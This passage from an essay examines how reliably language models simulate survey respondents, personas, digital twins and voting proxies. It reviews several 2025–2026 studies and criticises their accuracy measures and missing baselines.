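Newer models can reproduce some effects well. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, simulated 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines, some with a credibility label from an AI system. The label accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in the human ratings and 0.2% in GPT-5.2's. It also had a detectable effect on the ratings from the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, but accounted for about 17% of their variation. Both models would have passed a test that checked only whether the label had an effect.

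Effects that differ between groups are even harder to simulate. Hoq and Weninger cite replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in published psychology experiments but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another.

### Six measures on one Dutch panel

Measures of reliability can disagree even when applied to the same simulated answers. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built personas from people's pre-2023 answers to the LISS panel, which has surveyed the same Dutch households for years. They compared the personas' answers with what the same people said later, in two tests of 500 people each.

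The table shows three of the six measures for GPT-5.4 on the panel's regular questionnaires. The distance between distributions is 0 if they are identical. To compare clusters, Jia and colleagues grouped the human respondents by similarity of answers, did the same for the simulated respondents, and measured how well the two groupings agreed. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and a score near 0 means agreement no better than chance.

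| Information in the prompt | Exact matches | Distance between distributions | Agreement of clusters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about the person | 47.8% | 0.530 | 0.011 |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 | 0.000 |
| Facts and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 0.338 | 0.000 |
| The same, plus the most relevant earlier answers | 53.1% | 0.306 | 0.000 |

Compared with no information, the fullest persona reduces the distance between distributions by 42%, but it adds only about 5 points to the match rate and doesn't improve cluster agreement. Judged by the distributions alone, the personas appear to greatly improve the simulation, but they don't help someone who wants to divide the population into types.

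If people don't fall into distinct types, even their own answers a year later might produce different clusters. Measuring the same people again would show how high a cluster score to expect.

The personas were most accurate on questions where most people agree, and for people who usually give common answers. A simulation that gave everyone the most common answer would have the same strengths. Jia and colleagues didn't use that baseline because it requires the human answers they were trying to predict. They compared the full simulation with a model without a persona, which shows that personal information helps, but not whether the full simulation beats the most common answer.

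Jia and colleagues also found that accuracy was similar across gender, age and type of household. This is encouraging for predictions about individuals in those groups, but it doesn't show whether the groups' totals are right, because errors for men and women can go in opposite directions, as Claude's did in the simulated US elections.

Jia and colleagues advise survey researchers to be most cautious when using personas to predict individuals. They are most confident in estimates of distributions, especially when a question has few options and people mostly agree on the answer. They see personas as most useful for designing surveys and testing questions early.

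### Whether population research needs faithful individuals

Someone who uses silicon samples could object that population research has never required an accurate simulation of each individual. Pollsters don't need a particular respondent to be typical or even consistent for a survey to work. Argyle and colleagues claimed accuracy only for groups when they introduced silicon sampling.

Using a simulation to estimate an average is reasonable if the simulation has been accurate on similar questions and the decision can tolerate errors of the size seen there. It is also reasonable when mistakes would do little harm. A company that simulates reactions to 50 slogans and then tests the best five on real people loses little if the simulation misranks a few.

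The comparison with pollsters is limited, though, because errors that come from a single model often don't average out in a large sample the way noise in people's ratings mostly does. A pollster can also expect next month's poll to work because it will again ask a sample of the people whose opinions it reports. Having matched past totals doesn't give a simulation's users a similar reason to trust it on new questions, particularly if those totals were in the model's training data. Evidence that the simulation also predicts individuals would make its new estimates more believable, though the treatment-effect results suggest that even this would not be enough for every purpose.

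The defence also does not cover using the simulated rows for other purposes when only the average has been validated. Comparing small groups, finding types of customers and estimating the effect of a message each require a separate test.

A product meant to answer for a particular person rests on a much stronger claim. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, Chan, Di and colleagues (2025) built digital twins that fill in surveys for paid online workers. A twin answers a question when the model gives its prediction a probability above 75%, and the worker answers the rest. In a test with 88 workers, the twins answered about half of the questions. Their answers differed from the workers' own by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale, which Chan and colleagues describe as a high degree of accuracy.

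They don't compare this with the error from predicting the average answer. The model may well be most confident on questions where nearly everyone agrees, and the average answer would also be accurate on those. A researcher who pays for these surveys expects the worker's own opinion. If the twin supplies little more than the average opinion, the researcher could have got that from a language model without recruiting anyone. One of the researchers Chan and colleagues interviewed made nearly this point.

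A voting proxy needs the strictest evidence. Because a proxy that always votes with the majority is wrong about every dissenter, developers should report accuracy separately for people who disagree with the majority. They should also compare the proxy's overall accuracy with the accuracy of always choosing the more popular option.

Casting a ballot in a resident's name implies that she would have voted that way, and the only way to test this is to compare the proxy's votes with her own. Defenders of proxies can point out that an anonymous voting rule needs only the right set of ballots. But if that is all that matters, the town does not need to assign a proxy to each resident. It could publish the simulated result as an estimate of public opinion and let the council weigh it like any other poll.
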